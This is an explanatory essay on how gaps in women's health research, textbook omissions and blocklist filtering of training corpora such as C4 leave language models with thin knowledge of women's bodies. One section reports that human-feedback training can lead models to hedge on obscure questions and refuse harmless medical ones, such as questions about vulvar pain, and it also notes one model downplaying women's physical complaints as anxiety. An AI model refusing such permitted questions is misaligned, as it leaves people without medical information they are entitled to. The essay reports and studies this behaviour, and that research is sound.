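# How gaps in medical research on women carry over into the knowledge of AI models

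## How a neglected subject becomes a gap in a model

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and many people ask them medical questions. Developers train a model on an enormous collection of text, the training corpus, so its answers depend heavily on what people have written. People have written less about women's bodies than one might expect, because for much of the twentieth century medical researchers worked mainly with men and male animals. *Towards equitable AI for women's health* calls the exclusion of women from data collection the "gender data gap", and estimates that usable American data on women's health goes back about thirty years.

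The research record is everything that researchers have studied and published on a subject, whether or not any model learned from it. A gap is a subject on which the record, or the corpus, holds much less than its importance calls for. A fact is absent if nobody has measured it or written it down, or if no document in the corpus contains it. A rare fact is in the corpus, but in few documents. A larger model trained on the same text may pick up a rare fact but not an absent one, because the text doesn't contain it.

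### Sex and gender

*Twenty years of sex and gender science in health research* (Ahmed, Becker and colleagues, 2026) defines sex as biology, including chromosomes, hormones, anatomy and physiology, and gender as the social roles, behaviours, identities and institutions that shape how people live. Medical studies often fail to distinguish the two. A review of research on anxiety in young people, *Exploring the role of modifiable sex/gender-specific risk and protective factors for anxiety*, found 42 studies that used the word "gender", classified participants as male or female, and did not explain how they had determined this. Only 15 studies used terms consistently. *Sex- and gender-related aspects of patient safety in radiation oncology* classified 20 studies as dealing with sex and 17 as unclear. Such data can show that women and men fared differently, but not whether biology or social circumstances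 caused the difference.

In tests of AI models, the label carries even less information. In *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms*, Krieger, Hameed and colleagues (2025) swapped "man" and "woman" in hospital notes and called the result a difference by gender. They changed only the word, which did not reflect a patient's hormone levels or life history.

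### How developers make a language model

Developers start by collecting text. For a family of open models, the K2 Team combined huge copies of the public web with Wikipedia, law reports, patents, and abstracts and full papers from PubMed, the main index of medical research (*K2-Horizon*, 2026). To filter this text, the team's software identified the language of each web page, dropped unwanted web addresses, cleaned the text line by line, stripped out personal information, removed duplicates and graded the rest for quality. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that safety filters commonly use simple rules. The crudest is a blocklist, which removes any sentence or page containing a listed word from the corpus.

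Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, and it gives the model most of its knowledge. Across trillions of tokens (words or parts of words), the model predicts the next token in a text, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual token. The program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output. Pretraining does not check whether a sentence is true, so the model learns common errors in the same way as common facts, since both help it predict the text.

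Much of the training text is no longer written by people. About 10 trillion of the tokens for K2-Horizon came from other models or from automatic rewriting. The team left most of this synthetic text unverified, reasoning that a document with a wrong final answer still contains thousands of useful tokens. Synthetic text can repeat, rephrase and combine what people have found, but it can't supply the results of examinations that no one carried out.

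Later stages of training specialise the model for its job. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses "midtraining" for any phase between pretraining and posttraining, usually on more specialised text, and "posttraining" for the final training on a much smaller set of material. Posttraining often includes human feedback, in which people compare answers and developers adjust the model towards the kind that people preferred. Posttraining is a poor time to teach a model medicine. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), by Yandex's Alice AI Team, cites earlier findings that models learn unfamiliar facts slowly when developers tune them on example answers, and that intensive training on new facts can make models invent answers more often.

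The model never examines a patient or dissects a tissue sample during this process. Some systems use retrieval, which lets a model search documents while it answers, but a search also returns only what somebody recorded.

### Five routes to a gap

Tarn disease is an invented disorder of the small blood vessels, used here as an example. Its first sign is numb fingers in most men and pain in the vulva in most women. The model's training corpus contains 4,000 documents that list numb fingers as the first sign, with no mention of sex. This is a male default, meaning a finding made mainly in men or male animals and reported as true of everyone. The fact about women can fail to reach the model in five ways.

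| Route | What happened | Published documents with the fact | Corpus documents with the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never studied | Researchers enrolled only men | 0 | 0 |
| Not reported separately | Researchers enrolled women but pooled the results | 0 | 0 |
| Rarely repeated | A few papers appeared and nobody took them up | 4 | 4 |
| Filtered out | A blocklist removed pages containing "vulva" | 120 | 6 |
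| Crowded out | The fact survived beside a far commoner claim | 60 | 60 |

The simplest case is a subject that has never been studied, which happens in some fields. The Transmitter's *Large-scale neuroimaging datasets often lack information specific to women's health* points out, for brain scans, that models cannot be trained on data that do not exist.

Pooling men's and women's results is harder to spot, because women did take part. In a hypothetical study of 800 men and 200 women, numb fingers were the first symptom for 640 of the men and 60 of the women, but the paper reports only that they came first in 70% of patients. That figure is correct, but it would be the same if the symptom came first in 70% of each sex, so neither a reader nor a model can work out from it that the rate among women was 30%. The separate figures are in the study's files but were never published.

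Four papers put the fact in the corpus, but probably too few times for a model to learn it. In the experiments of *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026), models rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer in training, and recall rose between about 10 and 100 appearances. The 4,000 other documents on Tarn disease probably help little. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) concludes that recall depends on how many documents connect the specific fact to the specific name, and that general prominence is a weak substitute. The number of appearances needed varies with scale, meaning the size of the model, the size of its corpus and the amount of computation used in training. In *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), larger models correctly recalled scientific papers with fewer citations.

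Filtering can make a well-covered fact rare in the corpus. In the example, most of the 120 documents might be clinic leaflets and patients' pages that the filter removes because they use the ordinary anatomical word, and the six that remain might be papers that use another term. A page can also be missing from the corpus because no crawler fetched it.

Sixty documents would normally give a model a fair chance of learning the women's symptom, but they make up only about 1.5% of the 4,060 that name a first sign of Tarn disease. A model that has learned to predict the likeliest continuation will therefore answer "numb fingers". It may give the women's symptom if the question specifies a woman, but it almost certainly won't otherwise. An older error can outnumber its correction in the same way. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) searched an open corpus for the titles of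 medical reviews and found that mentions fell almost steadily with the year of publication. The oldest reviews had had the most time to spread across the web.

### Telling a gap from other failures

Someone who asks a model about Tarn disease in women and gets a bad answer cannot tell from that answer what went wrong. The model may have a gap in its knowledge, or it may have repeated a stereotype, given outdated advice, refused to answer or made something up. A test designed to detect one of these problems can miss another.

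The usual test for a gap is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. *A Women's Health Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2025), for example, has 96 open-ended prompts across five medical specialties. Each response has to be marked against a reference answer, called a gold standard if people trust it enough to treat it as true. The marker is often another language model, known as a model judge. A low score doesn't show whether a model lacks a fact or has stored it but failed to recall it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* They tested whether models could complete a Wikipedia passage cut off just before a fact, then asked about the same fact in plain questions. The strongest models had stored 95–98% of the 2,150 facts. But Gemini-3-Pro directly recalled only 63.3% of its stored facts from the least-visited pages,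 against 84.6% from the most-visited. Wikipedia tends to cover fairly prominent facts, so these figures don't indicate how much gynaecology a model has stored.

A stereotype is an association that the model applies more strongly than the facts warrant. Depression is roughly one and a half to two times as common in women as in men, but the models in *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) assigned psychiatric cases to women almost without exception. The standard test for stereotypes is the sex-swap test, which gives a model two cases identical except for the patient's stated sex or gender, as with Krieger and colleagues' swapped hospital notes. A model that had absorbed the male default for Tarn disease would pass this test because it would predict numb fingers for both the man and the woman.

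Testing whether a model repeats outdated advice requires questions with both an old and a current answer. Vladika and colleagues assembled 512 such questions from medical reviews whose verdict had changed, and eight models gave the superseded verdict 32–41% of the time. There were only three possible verdicts, so random guessing would produce the superseded one about 33% of the time, and the result alone is weak evidence that the models memorised old advice. Models can also fail to apply current advice when they are given it. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested models that had been given the updated guideline. The strongest model recognised the change in 98.0% of cases but fully applied it in 77.9%.

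Measuring refusals requires counting how often a model fails to answer harmless questions, ideally with each question asked in both clinical and everyday words. A model that declines to discuss vulvar pain may still have learned the relevant facts. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) report in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* that training on human feedback can lead models to hedge on obscure questions and to refuse harmless ones on safety grounds. Their evidence concerns rare subjects in general and does not show whether women's health is affected more than others.

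When a model has nothing reliable to draw on, it may invent an answer that is fluent but false. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) derives a lower limit on such errors from the share of questions whose answer appears exactly once in the training data. To catch invented answers, testers have to include questions that nobody can answer yet and give credit for saying that the answer is unknown. If researchers have studied Tarn disease only in men, for example, testers could ask for its first sign in women. Ordinary benchmarks leave such questions out because they have no reference answer.

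### The inheritance argument

The reasoning that links medical history to AI models usually runs like this:

1. The research record on women is incomplete.
2. The training corpus reflects the research record.
3. A model knows only what its corpus holds.
4. So the model's knowledge of women is incomplete.

Krieger and colleagues and *A Women's Health Benchmark for Large Language Models* both give a version of this argument as background. Neither tests it, because both look only at what models produce. Testing it would require a different kind of evidence for each premise.

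Every research record is incomplete, so the first premise has to be that the record on women is thinner than the record on men, or thinner than the subject's importance warrants. The evidence comes from audits of who took part in studies and whether researchers analysed the results by sex. Part of the cause is historical. Ahmed and colleagues recount that the US drug regulator recommended in 1977 that early trials exclude women who could become pregnant, and that the law did not require clinical research funded by the National Institutes of Health to include women until 1993.

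Testing the second premise requires counting the documents in a corpus, which outsiders can do only if the developer has opened it. Commercial developers mostly keep theirs secret, but Yandex's team examined its own. The team retrieved web pages that were useful for answering factual questions in Russian, confirmed that adding them to the training data raised scores, and then checked how many were already in the corpus. It found that 35% had reached the final corpus, 24% had been in the raw collection but were filtered out, and 41% had never been in the raw collection. The questions were general, not specifically about women, so a corpus can lack most of the useful pages on a subject even when nobody set out to neglect it. A corpus can also contain information that the research record lacks, since a woman with Tarn disease may have described her pain on a forum years before any researcher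 asked about it.

Training experiments bear on the third premise. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) compared models trained with and without documents that a blocklist had flagged. The premise is false if taken literally. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) use an older distinction between arbitrary facts, which a model has to see, and systematic facts, which follow from rules. Mathematics has many systematic facts, and models have produced new results there. Uzunoglu and colleagues argue that scientific discoveries fall somewhere in between. They trained models on the November 2024 version of a materials database, then asked for materials that first appeared in the September 2025 version. The models recovered some of them exactly. When the team tested unseen materials from the 2024 version, correct discoveries and false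 proposals increased together.

Medical facts probably range from those that can be inferred from other knowledge to those that have to be measured. Someone who knew how small vessels supply the vulva might guess that Tarn disease could hurt there, but finding the share of women in whom it hurts there first requires counting them. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, extra reasoning before the answer let a model get right 40–65% of the facts it had stored but could not recall directly, and only 5–20% of those it had not stored. For facts that rest on measurement, a model knows roughly what its training corpus contains, though retrieval gives it a second source, and it may not know rare facts even when the corpus contains them.

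Even where this conclusion holds, it means only that a model lacks knowledge. It does not show that any given model, let alone every model, will treat women's symptoms as emotional. *Sex and gender in digital mental health* describes an experiment on 617 care records in which the researcher changed only the pronouns and gendered terms. Google's Gemma played down the women's physical problems as anxiety and sensitivity, while Meta's Llama 3 did not. The article attributes this difference between the models to one model's training choices.

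## Audits of the medical record on women

Researchers audit the research record on women by sampling trials, laboratory papers, grants or textbooks and counting how many include women or female animals, and how many contain separate information about them. Women and female animals now appear in much more research than they used to, but separate results for them are still uncommon.

### Clinical trials

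After thalidomide and diethylstilbestrol harmed the children of women who had taken them during pregnancy, many governments excluded pregnant women from drug trials, according to *A Sex- and Gender-Based Analysis of Adverse Drug Reactions*. The exclusion soon grew to cover all women of reproductive age, because researchers regarded them all as potentially pregnant. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) followed the same reasoning in its 1977 advice, which it reversed in 1993, the year of the law on research funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). *Twenty years and still counting* (Mazure and Jones, 2015) describes the NIH as the world's largest single funder of biomedical research and the FDA as the world's most influential drug regulator, so their rules affected the medical record far beyond the United States.

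More women joined trials after that, in Europe and Australia as well as the United States, but most studies still did not analyse their results by sex. *Sex differences in pharmacokinetics predict adverse drug reactions in women* (Zucker and Prendergast, 2020) cites a 2018 review of 107 NIH-funded randomised trials that had enrolled both women and men. Only 26% reported at least one outcome by sex or adjusted for sex, and 72% left sex out of the analysis. *A Sex- and Gender-Based Analysis of Adverse Drug Reactions* describes a check of 100 Canadian trials, which found that 98% stated the sex of the participants, 6% compared the sexes and 4% published separate data.

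The American figure is based on a looser count than the other because it includes trials that only adjusted for sex. Adjustment can make the overall result more accurate, but it doesn't show how the women fared. Most of these trials therefore resemble the pooled study of Tarn disease.

Researchers sometimes have a good reason not to draw conclusions about women from a single trial. If only 40 women took part, the result for them may be mostly due to chance. The numbers are still worth reporting, because other researchers could combine them with those from other small trials.

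### Animal studies

Much medical research starts with animals, and for decades those animals were mostly male. *Unmasking the Adverse Impacts of Sex Bias on Science and Research Animal* traces this to early studies that suggested female rats learned less consistently than males. In the 1960s, prominent publications encouraged researchers to use few animals and to reduce variation by using only one sex. By the late 1970s, many reports had described differences between males and females, but the practice of studying only males still became entrenched.

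The usual justification for studying only males was that the oestrous cycle makes females more variable. Mogil and Chanda tested this for pain by comparing responses in forty strains of inbred mice, and found no difference in variability between the sexes. *How to study the impact of sex and gender in medical research* describes their result alongside the best-known audit of the field, which Annaliese Beery and Irving Zucker published in 2011. They looked at papers from 2009 in ten biological disciplines. In eight of the disciplines, studies of males alone significantly outnumbered studies of females alone, and in neuroscience the ratio was 5.5 to 1.

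In 2016 the NIH began to require researchers to consider sex as a biological variable in studies of vertebrate animals and humans. In *A 10-year follow-up study of sex inclusion in the biological sciences*, Woitowich, Beery and Woodruff (2020) repeated the audit with papers from 2019. They covered nine of the original disciplines and 34 of the original journals, and took the first 20 eligible articles from most journals.

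| | 2009 papers | 2019 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Articles examined | 841 | 720 |
| Used both sexes | 28% | 49% |
| Used both sexes, neuroscience | 29% | 63% |
| Used both sexes, immunology | 16% | 46% |
| Used both sexes, pharmacology | 33% | 29% |
| Analysed by sex, as a share of articles using both | 50% | 42% |
| Analysed by sex, as a share of all articles | about 14% | about 21% |

The fall from 50% to 42% was not statistically significant, and Woitowich and colleagues treat it as a lack of progress. The last row, calculated from their counts, is a little more encouraging. The share of all articles with an analysis by sex rose by about half because so many more studies used both sexes. The NIH policy doesn't require analysis by sex, so it is not very surprising that inclusion rose faster than analysis.

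Many of the newer papers also leave out information that readers need. Among those that included both sexes, 27% did not report how many animals or people of each sex took part. In neuroscience, the field with the largest increase in inclusion, the figure was 52%. Only two of the 720 articles reported that the researchers had looked for a difference between the sexes, found none and therefore pooled the data. In the other pooled studies, readers can't tell whether the researchers found no difference or didn't look for one.

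The 49% is probably too high. One person classified all the articles and counted a paper as using both sexes even if one experiment used males and another used females. The audit also has no comparison group, so it cannot show how much of the change was due to the NIH policy. *On the importance of including both sexes in animal studies* (2026) still finds a clear male bias in preclinical research, and notes that a suitable design can detect sex differences without using more animals.

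### Drug doses

Zolpidem, a sleeping pill sold as Ambien, is the standard example of the problems that can arise when women and men take the same dose. The FDA approved it in 1992 and halved the recommended dose for women in 2013, after reports of impaired thinking among women on the standard dose had accumulated for two decades.

Part of the explanation is pharmacokinetics, or how the body absorbs, distributes and clears a drug. Hormones and anatomy both affect these processes, as Aljohmani and Yildiz note in *Biological sex differences in pharmacokinetics and adverse drug reactions* (2025). In a study by Greenblatt and colleagues, which Zucker and Prendergast cite, women's total exposure to zolpidem averaged 40–50% more than men's after the same dose. If exposure is proportional to dose, a woman on half the dose gets about 70–75% of the exposure of a man on the full dose, so halving more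 than corrects for the difference in blood levels. Halving the dose makes more sense if women are also more sensitive to a given amount of the drug, as Greenblatt and colleagues concluded in a later review.

Richardson and colleagues attribute women's higher zolpidem levels to lower body weight rather than sex, and cite Greenblatt's study in support. If they are right, doctors should set the dose by weight, and a small man needs the lower dose as much as a small woman does. Zucker and Prendergast reply that Greenblatt's study contradicts this, because weight accounted for only part of the difference. In the later review, women cleared zolpidem 35% more slowly than men, and weight did not explain this.

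Zucker and Prendergast seem to have the stronger argument on zolpidem, but their general case is less secure. Their finding that correcting for height, weight or body composition removes only a minority of sex differences in drug levels is relevant evidence. But they also rely on an analysis that adjusted for age, number of medicines and body mass index and still found more adverse reactions in women. Body mass index measures weight relative to height, and a man usually weighs more than a woman with the same index because he is taller. Adjusting for it therefore leaves much of the difference in weight. Zucker and Prendergast themselves say that the effect of weight needs to be checked for each drug.

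Their main contribution is a comparison of 86 drugs with a known sex difference in pharmacokinetics, which they found by searching the literature. Of these, 76 reached higher levels or lasted longer in women. They had clinical data on adverse reactions for 59 of the drugs, and for 52 of those 59 (88%), the sex with the greater exposure also had more adverse reactions.

Women had more reactions to nearly every drug on the list, which weakens the evidence that higher blood levels cause the extra reactions. They had more from 50 of the 52 drugs with higher levels in women, and from four of the seven with higher levels in men. Guessing "women" for every drug would have been right for 54 of the 59, slightly better than the 52 that blood levels predicted correctly. Women also take more different medicines each year than men, 5.0 against 3.7, which may account for some of their reactions. The difference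 between 50 of 52 and four of seven does suggest that blood levels matter, but seven drugs are too few to tell how much.

Zucker and Prendergast left out drugs without a known sex difference, so their comparison also doesn't show that most drugs reach higher levels in women. A survey of 300 applications to the FDA between 1994 and 2000 gives a better idea of how common such differences are. In 31% of the studies, drug levels in women and men differed by more than 20%. For 11 drugs the gap was over 40%, yet none came with advice to adjust the dose by sex.

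For many older drugs, only the manufacturer and the regulator can check for sex differences in how the body handles them, because the FDA's public database generally lacks pharmacokinetic data for drugs approved before 2000. Any difference that a company measured but never published is missing from the public record. Dosing practice has changed little since the comparison appeared, and *Redesigning medicine* (2025) reports that sex-specific guidance is still largely absent.

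### Research funding

Future knowledge depends partly on what funders pay for now. The most detailed count of US government spending on women's health research is in *A New Vision for Women's Health Research* (2025), by a committee of the National Academies, the country's main scientific advisory body. The committee examined the abstracts of all NIH grants from 2013 to 2023, using methods that included a large language model, and people adjudicated the results. It classed $33 billion of the $376.2 billion in grants, or 8.8%, as research on women's health. That share fell from 9.7% in 2013 to 7.9% in 2023, while total grant spending grew.

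The NIH's own figure is about 10%. Its institutes decide which projects count and what fraction of each to include. If a laboratory study's relevance to women is unclear, an institute can enter half its cost. The National Academies committee found many grants in the NIH's category that did not seem to concern women's health, though it could judge only from titles, abstracts and short statements of relevance. The two figures are so close that it hardly matters which one is used.

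The other 91.2% did not all go to men, because it includes research about neither sex in particular, such as most work on how cells repair DNA. The committee did not work out what share would be right, which would depend on how much illness each condition causes and how much researchers already know about it. The downward trend is therefore better evidence of neglect than the 8.8% figure.

Spending also varied widely between subjects. Breast cancer received more than any other women's condition in the committee's count. The NIH reported that spending on endometriosis rose by 89.7% between 2020 and 2022, while spending on vulvodynia, a form of chronic vulvar pain, fell by 37.9%. Spending on some subjects was hard to track. The NIH had no public spending category for polycystic ovary syndrome until 2022, and it reported one for menopause in 2024 only after Congress asked. Menstruation still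 had none when the committee wrote its report. The NIH doesn't apply new categories to past years, so the public can't use them to see whether earlier spending rose or fell.

### What researchers know about the clitoris

Anatomical knowledge does not always accumulate. In *Innervation pattern and fiber counts of the human dorsal nerve of clitoris*, Tunçkol, Heim and colleagues (2024) recount that physicians investigated the clitoris in the sixteenth century and that the anatomist Kobelt later studied it in detail. Later accounts often reduced it to the glans, the small visible tip, although most of the organ is internal. A body extends back from the glans and divides into two legs, the crura, which run along the pubic bones. Two bulbs of erectile tissue lie nearby.

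The Australian urologist Helen O'Connell did much to revive attention to the anatomy of the clitoris. As a trainee surgeon in the 1980s, she studied from *Last's Anatomy*, a standard surgical text. In AusDoc's *‘Women’s anatomy was not considered normal’*, she said that the book had almost nothing on the clitoris and described female anatomy as a "failure" of male development. She published findings from dissections in 1998 and a fuller account of the organ's structure, based on magnetic resonance imaging, in 2005.

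Puppo (2011), in *Anatomy of the Clitoris*, disputes that O'Connell filled a gap, objecting that anatomy textbooks already described the organ and that anatomists do not accept some of the newer terms, including "clitoral bulbs". The disagreement is partly about names, but it also affects the organ's described size, since the clitoris is considerably larger if the bulbs are part of it. Puppo is right that descriptions existed, but O'Connell's experience suggests that some students could not find them in the books they used.

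The number of nerves in the clitoris is a clearer case of missing knowledge. For decades, newspapers and magazines repeated, without checking, that it has 8,000 nerve endings. Live Science traced the figure to *The Clitoris*, a 1976 book by Thomas Lowry and Thea Snyder Lowry, which extended the findings of a study of cows to people. There was no human count to check the figure against.

Uloko, Isabey and Peters published the first count of nerve fibres in the human clitoris in *How many nerve fibers innervate the human glans clitoris* (2023). They collected small pieces of the dorsal nerve, the main sensory nerve of the clitoris, from seven transmasculine patients during genital surgery. Two of the pieces contained too little nerve tissue. In the other five, they counted an average of 5,140 fibres with a myelin sheath, the fatty insulation around many nerve fibres. The clitoris has one dorsal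 nerve on each side, so they doubled the average to get a total of about 10,280.

A year later, Tunçkol and colleagues found far fewer fibres in tissue from donated bodies, with an average of 3,137 on each side, or about 6,270 in all. Only 71% of these had a myelin sheath, so their count of myelinated fibres is less than half that of Uloko and colleagues. Age may be one reason, as the donors had died at 75 to 98, and the two teams also prepared and stained the tissue differently. Both samples are very small. The figure from cows falls between the two human estimates and may turn out to be roughly right, although fibres and endings are not quite equivalent, because one fibre can branch into several endings.

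Some of this research is recent for men too. The same Berlin laboratory published its nerve fiber count for the penis, based on five donors, only in 2023, in *Fiber counts and architecture of the human dorsal penile nerve* (Tunçkol, Purkart and colleagues). But according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Just Made the Most Complete Map of the Clitoris’s Sensory Nerve*, researchers mapped the course of the nerves in the penis about thirty years ago, whereas the first three-dimensional map of the nerves inside the clitoral glans dates from March 2026.

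To map the nerves of the clitoris, Ju Young Lee and colleagues scanned two donated pelvises with intense X-rays from a particle accelerator. The scans showed that the dorsal nerve branches extensively at the glans, although earlier work had suggested that it shrinks as it approaches. The nerve also supplies the clitoral hood, which surgeons sometimes cut in cosmetic operations. Both donors were past menopause, and the team did not trace the autonomic nerves, which help control arousal.

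The same article cites the 2023 estimate of more than 10,000 fibres but omits the lower 2024 count. If other outlets do the same, the higher figure will displace the lower one.

### What textbooks print

Hayes and Temple-Smith (2022), in *New context, new content*, examined how anatomy textbooks have described the vulva since the nineteenth century. The 78 textbooks they report analysing are editions of only seven titles, and 40 of them are editions of *Gray's Anatomy*. Publishers also borrowed each other's pictures. The sample is good for following a few influential books over time, but it is much less varied than 78 unrelated textbooks would be.

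The first edition of *Gray's*, in 1858, had a drawing that showed the clitoris fairly prominently and labelled both the glans and the body. In the 1893 edition the clitoris was smaller relative to the parts around it, and by 1913 only one label remained. The drawing then stayed the same until 2008, when the publisher replaced it with a colour illustration and photographs that label all the parts. All the British editions that Hayes and Temple-Smith examined included the clitoris, but for most of the twentieth century the book showed less of it than it had in 1858. Until 2008, the text also described the clitoris by comparison with the penis.

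Other books also lost information. Early editions of *Clinically Oriented Anatomy* said that the inner labia may protrude beyond the outer ones in women who have had children. Later editions dropped the sentence, although they printed photographs of protruding inner labia, which a model trained only on the text cannot see. None of the current books gave measurements of the vulva or described its normal variation, whereas all the titles mentioned variation in breasts.

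The measurements were available in research. In an earlier analysis of ten studies published between 2005 and 2020, Hayes and Temple-Smith had found that labia ranged from 5 to 100 millimetres in length and from 1 to 60 millimetres in width, that asymmetry was common, and that inner labia protruded more often than not. *Gray's* did include an extra labial fold that occurs in about 5% of women.

*The importance of diverse and accurate descriptions of genital anatomy in textbooks* (Beni, Fisher and Longhurst, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion from a broader sample of 32 anatomy books published from 2007 to 2021. Only 12 labelled every named part of the clitoris. Fourteen had photographs of an undissected clitoris, but these showed only nine women in total because publishers reused the images. Two books gave a combined length for the body and glans, one of 2 centimetres and the other of 3 to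 4. Four studies that Beni and colleagues cite found averages between 3.7 and 4.5 centimetres.

Beni and colleagues also counted 3,507 uses of "penis" and 1,182 of "clitoris", a ratio of about three to one, though they give it as 2.6. These counts are weaker evidence than the missing labels and the wrong measurements. The penis also carries urine, so there is more reason for an anatomy book to mention it, and equal counts would not make a description accurate.

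Textbook audits are better evidence of what medical students read than of what a language model was trained on. A training corpus may include the ten studies of labial size, O'Connell's papers, clinic leaflets and women's own accounts, whether or not any textbook uses them. It may also contain more text from early editions of *Gray's* than from the new one, because the early editions are out of copyright and anyone can post them online. A gap in textbooks therefore doesn't prove a gap in the corpus, but it can make a fact appear less often, because people who write lecture notes, revision sites and quizzes often work from textbooks. A measurement that textbooks omit may appear in only a handful of papers.

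## What filtering removes from training corpora

Before training a model, developers discard most of the text they collect, including some accurate writing about women's bodies. They do this because much of the web is spam, duplicated pages or pornography. A web corpus is far too large for people to check, so developers use software to filter it.

### How developers clean a web corpus

The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), which Google researchers built to train a model called T5, is unusually well documented. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined it and published copies made with and without its blocklist. The raw material was the April 2019 snapshot from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The cleaning rules included these:

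1. Delete any line that has fewer than three words or does not end in a punctuation mark such as a full stop.
2. Discard pages with fewer than five sentences, and pages with "lorem ipsum" placeholder text.
3. Discard pages unless a language detector is at least 99% sure that they are in English.
4. Discard any page that contains a word on the blocklist.

Clinics often list symptoms in bullet points, and if the items have no full stops, the first rule deletes them and keeps the surrounding prose. The rules other than the blocklist cut the English text from 1.4 trillion tokens to 198 billion, so most of the loss was unrelated to offensive words.

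Many developers now use classifiers as well as fixed rules. A toxicity classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to estimate how likely a text is to be abusive or obscene. The developer picks a threshold, such as 80%, and removes everything that scores above it. Unlike a blocklist, a classifier can in principle distinguish an insult from a diagnosis that uses the same word.

A quality classifier compares each page with text that the developer trusts. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained one on samples from Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had recommended, then removed pages that looked too different. Such a classifier measures resemblance to the chosen sources rather than accuracy, so filtering might remove a forum post in which a woman with Tarn disease describes her pain correctly and keep a fluent article that repeats the male default.

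Outsiders often can't tell which of these filters a developer used. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and corpora. For ten of the models they list, including Claude, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, the report did not mention any filter for harmful text. In its report on Gemma, Google said only that it had used rules and classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content. These reports are from 2023 and 2024. The evidence below therefore comes from filters that developers have published, and today's leading models may use different ones.

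### Anatomical words on the blocklist

C4's blocklist came from Shutterstock, a stock photography company that used it to filter search suggestions and recommendations. In *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012), Shutterstock described its test for including a word as "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" and acknowledged that the answers were subjective. The test is sensible for a search box, where an unwanted suggestion can embarrass a customer. It is much less suitable for choosing what a model should learn, because "vulva" may be a poor search suggestion but is essential in a page about vulvar pain.

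An unattributed file on GitHub, *swearWords.json*, appears to be an older copy of the English list. It has about 340 entries, including every word that Dodge and colleagues or Stranisci and Hardmeier quote from the blocklist. The version used for C4 may have differed slightly. Most entries are slang, slurs or names of sexual practices, but some are ordinary medical words.

| | In the file | Not in the file |
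|---|---|---|
| Female | clitoris, vulva, vagina, G-spot, mound of Venus | labia, uterus, cervix, ovary |
| Male | penis, semen, ball sack | testicle, scrotum, prostate, foreskin |
| Both sexes | anus, rectum, genitals, nipple | breast, bladder, urethra |
| General | sex, intercourse, orgasm, ejaculation, rape | menstruation, menopause, contraception |

The list removes any page that mentions the penis or the vulva, but it contains more of the standard names for female organs than for male ones. That doesn't prove that it removes more pages about women, because "penis" is a common word. In the 32 anatomy books that Beni and colleagues examined, "penis" appeared about three times as often as "clitoris".

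The file lists "vagina" but not "vaginal", and "vulva" but not "vulvodynia". If the software matches only whole words, it might keep a research abstract on vulvodynia but remove a plain-language leaflet on the same condition that uses the word "vulva".

The entry "sex" may do the most damage to medical research. A paper that reports results by sex will normally use the word, while a paper that pools women and men can easily omit it. In the Tarn disease example, this entry would not remove the 4,000 documents that give numb fingers as the first sign, because they do not mention sex. It would remove a paper comparing women's and men's symptoms, even one with no anatomical words. The file also lists "xx", presumably because of its use in pornography. If the software ignores capitalization, that entry also removes pages about XX chromosomes.

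The blocklist also affected the vocabulary of the T5 model. T5's developers derived its tokens from the cleaned text, which no longer contained the listed words, so the model has no single token for "sex" and splits it into "s" and "ex". A model can still learn the word, but the missing token shows how thoroughly the filter had removed it.

Nobody seems to maintain the original list anymore. A successor by another author, *List-of-Dirty-Naughty-Obscene-and-Otherwise-Bad-Words_V2*, has nearly 13,000 English entries. It puts 51 common but doubtful words in a separate file, which has a category for medical, anatomical and biological terms. Its author recommends treating a listed word as one of several signs of low quality instead of deleting the page. A developer who followed this advice would probably lose fewer medical pages than C4 did.

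### What the blocklist removed from C4

The blocklist cut C4 from 395 million pages to 365 million, or by about 8%, but it removed about 21% of the text because the discarded pages were long. They averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for the pages that stayed. A single listed word is enough to delete a page, and a longer page has more chances to contain one. Full research papers and book chapters are therefore more likely to be removed than short summaries of the same work.

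Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 discarded pages and used software to sort them into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 of the clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others concerned science, medicine, infant care, religion, law and politics. The obscenity filter could remove pages about infant care because the GitHub file includes "nipple" and "suck", and a page about breastfeeding would often contain at least one of those words.

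Some of the clusters that made up the other 69% of the pages contained hate speech. The clusters show that the filter removed medical pages, but not whether it removed more about women than about men. Dodge and colleagues also read a sample of 50 discarded pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and judged 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Most of the removals in that sample were therefore correct, but mistakes were common.

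The losses also depended on how people write. The blocklist removed 42% of the pages that a classifier labelled African American English and 32% of those it labelled Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those it labelled White-aligned English. The classifier learned these categories from tweets and census data, so it may have mislabelled many web pages. But the differences are large, so Black and Hispanic women's accounts of their symptoms were probably more likely to be removed than white women's.

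C4 still contained a good deal of research, with the open-access publishers PLOS and Frontiers among its 25 largest sources. If the blocklist removed a clinic's web page, the same facts could still appear in a paper. Dodge and colleagues published the corpus with and without the blocklist applied, so researchers can count how many pages on a given condition it removed. Dodge and colleagues advise developers not to use blocklists on web text at all.

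C4 is an old corpus, but developers have kept using it. It is part of RedPajama, an open copy of the training data for Meta's first Llama model.

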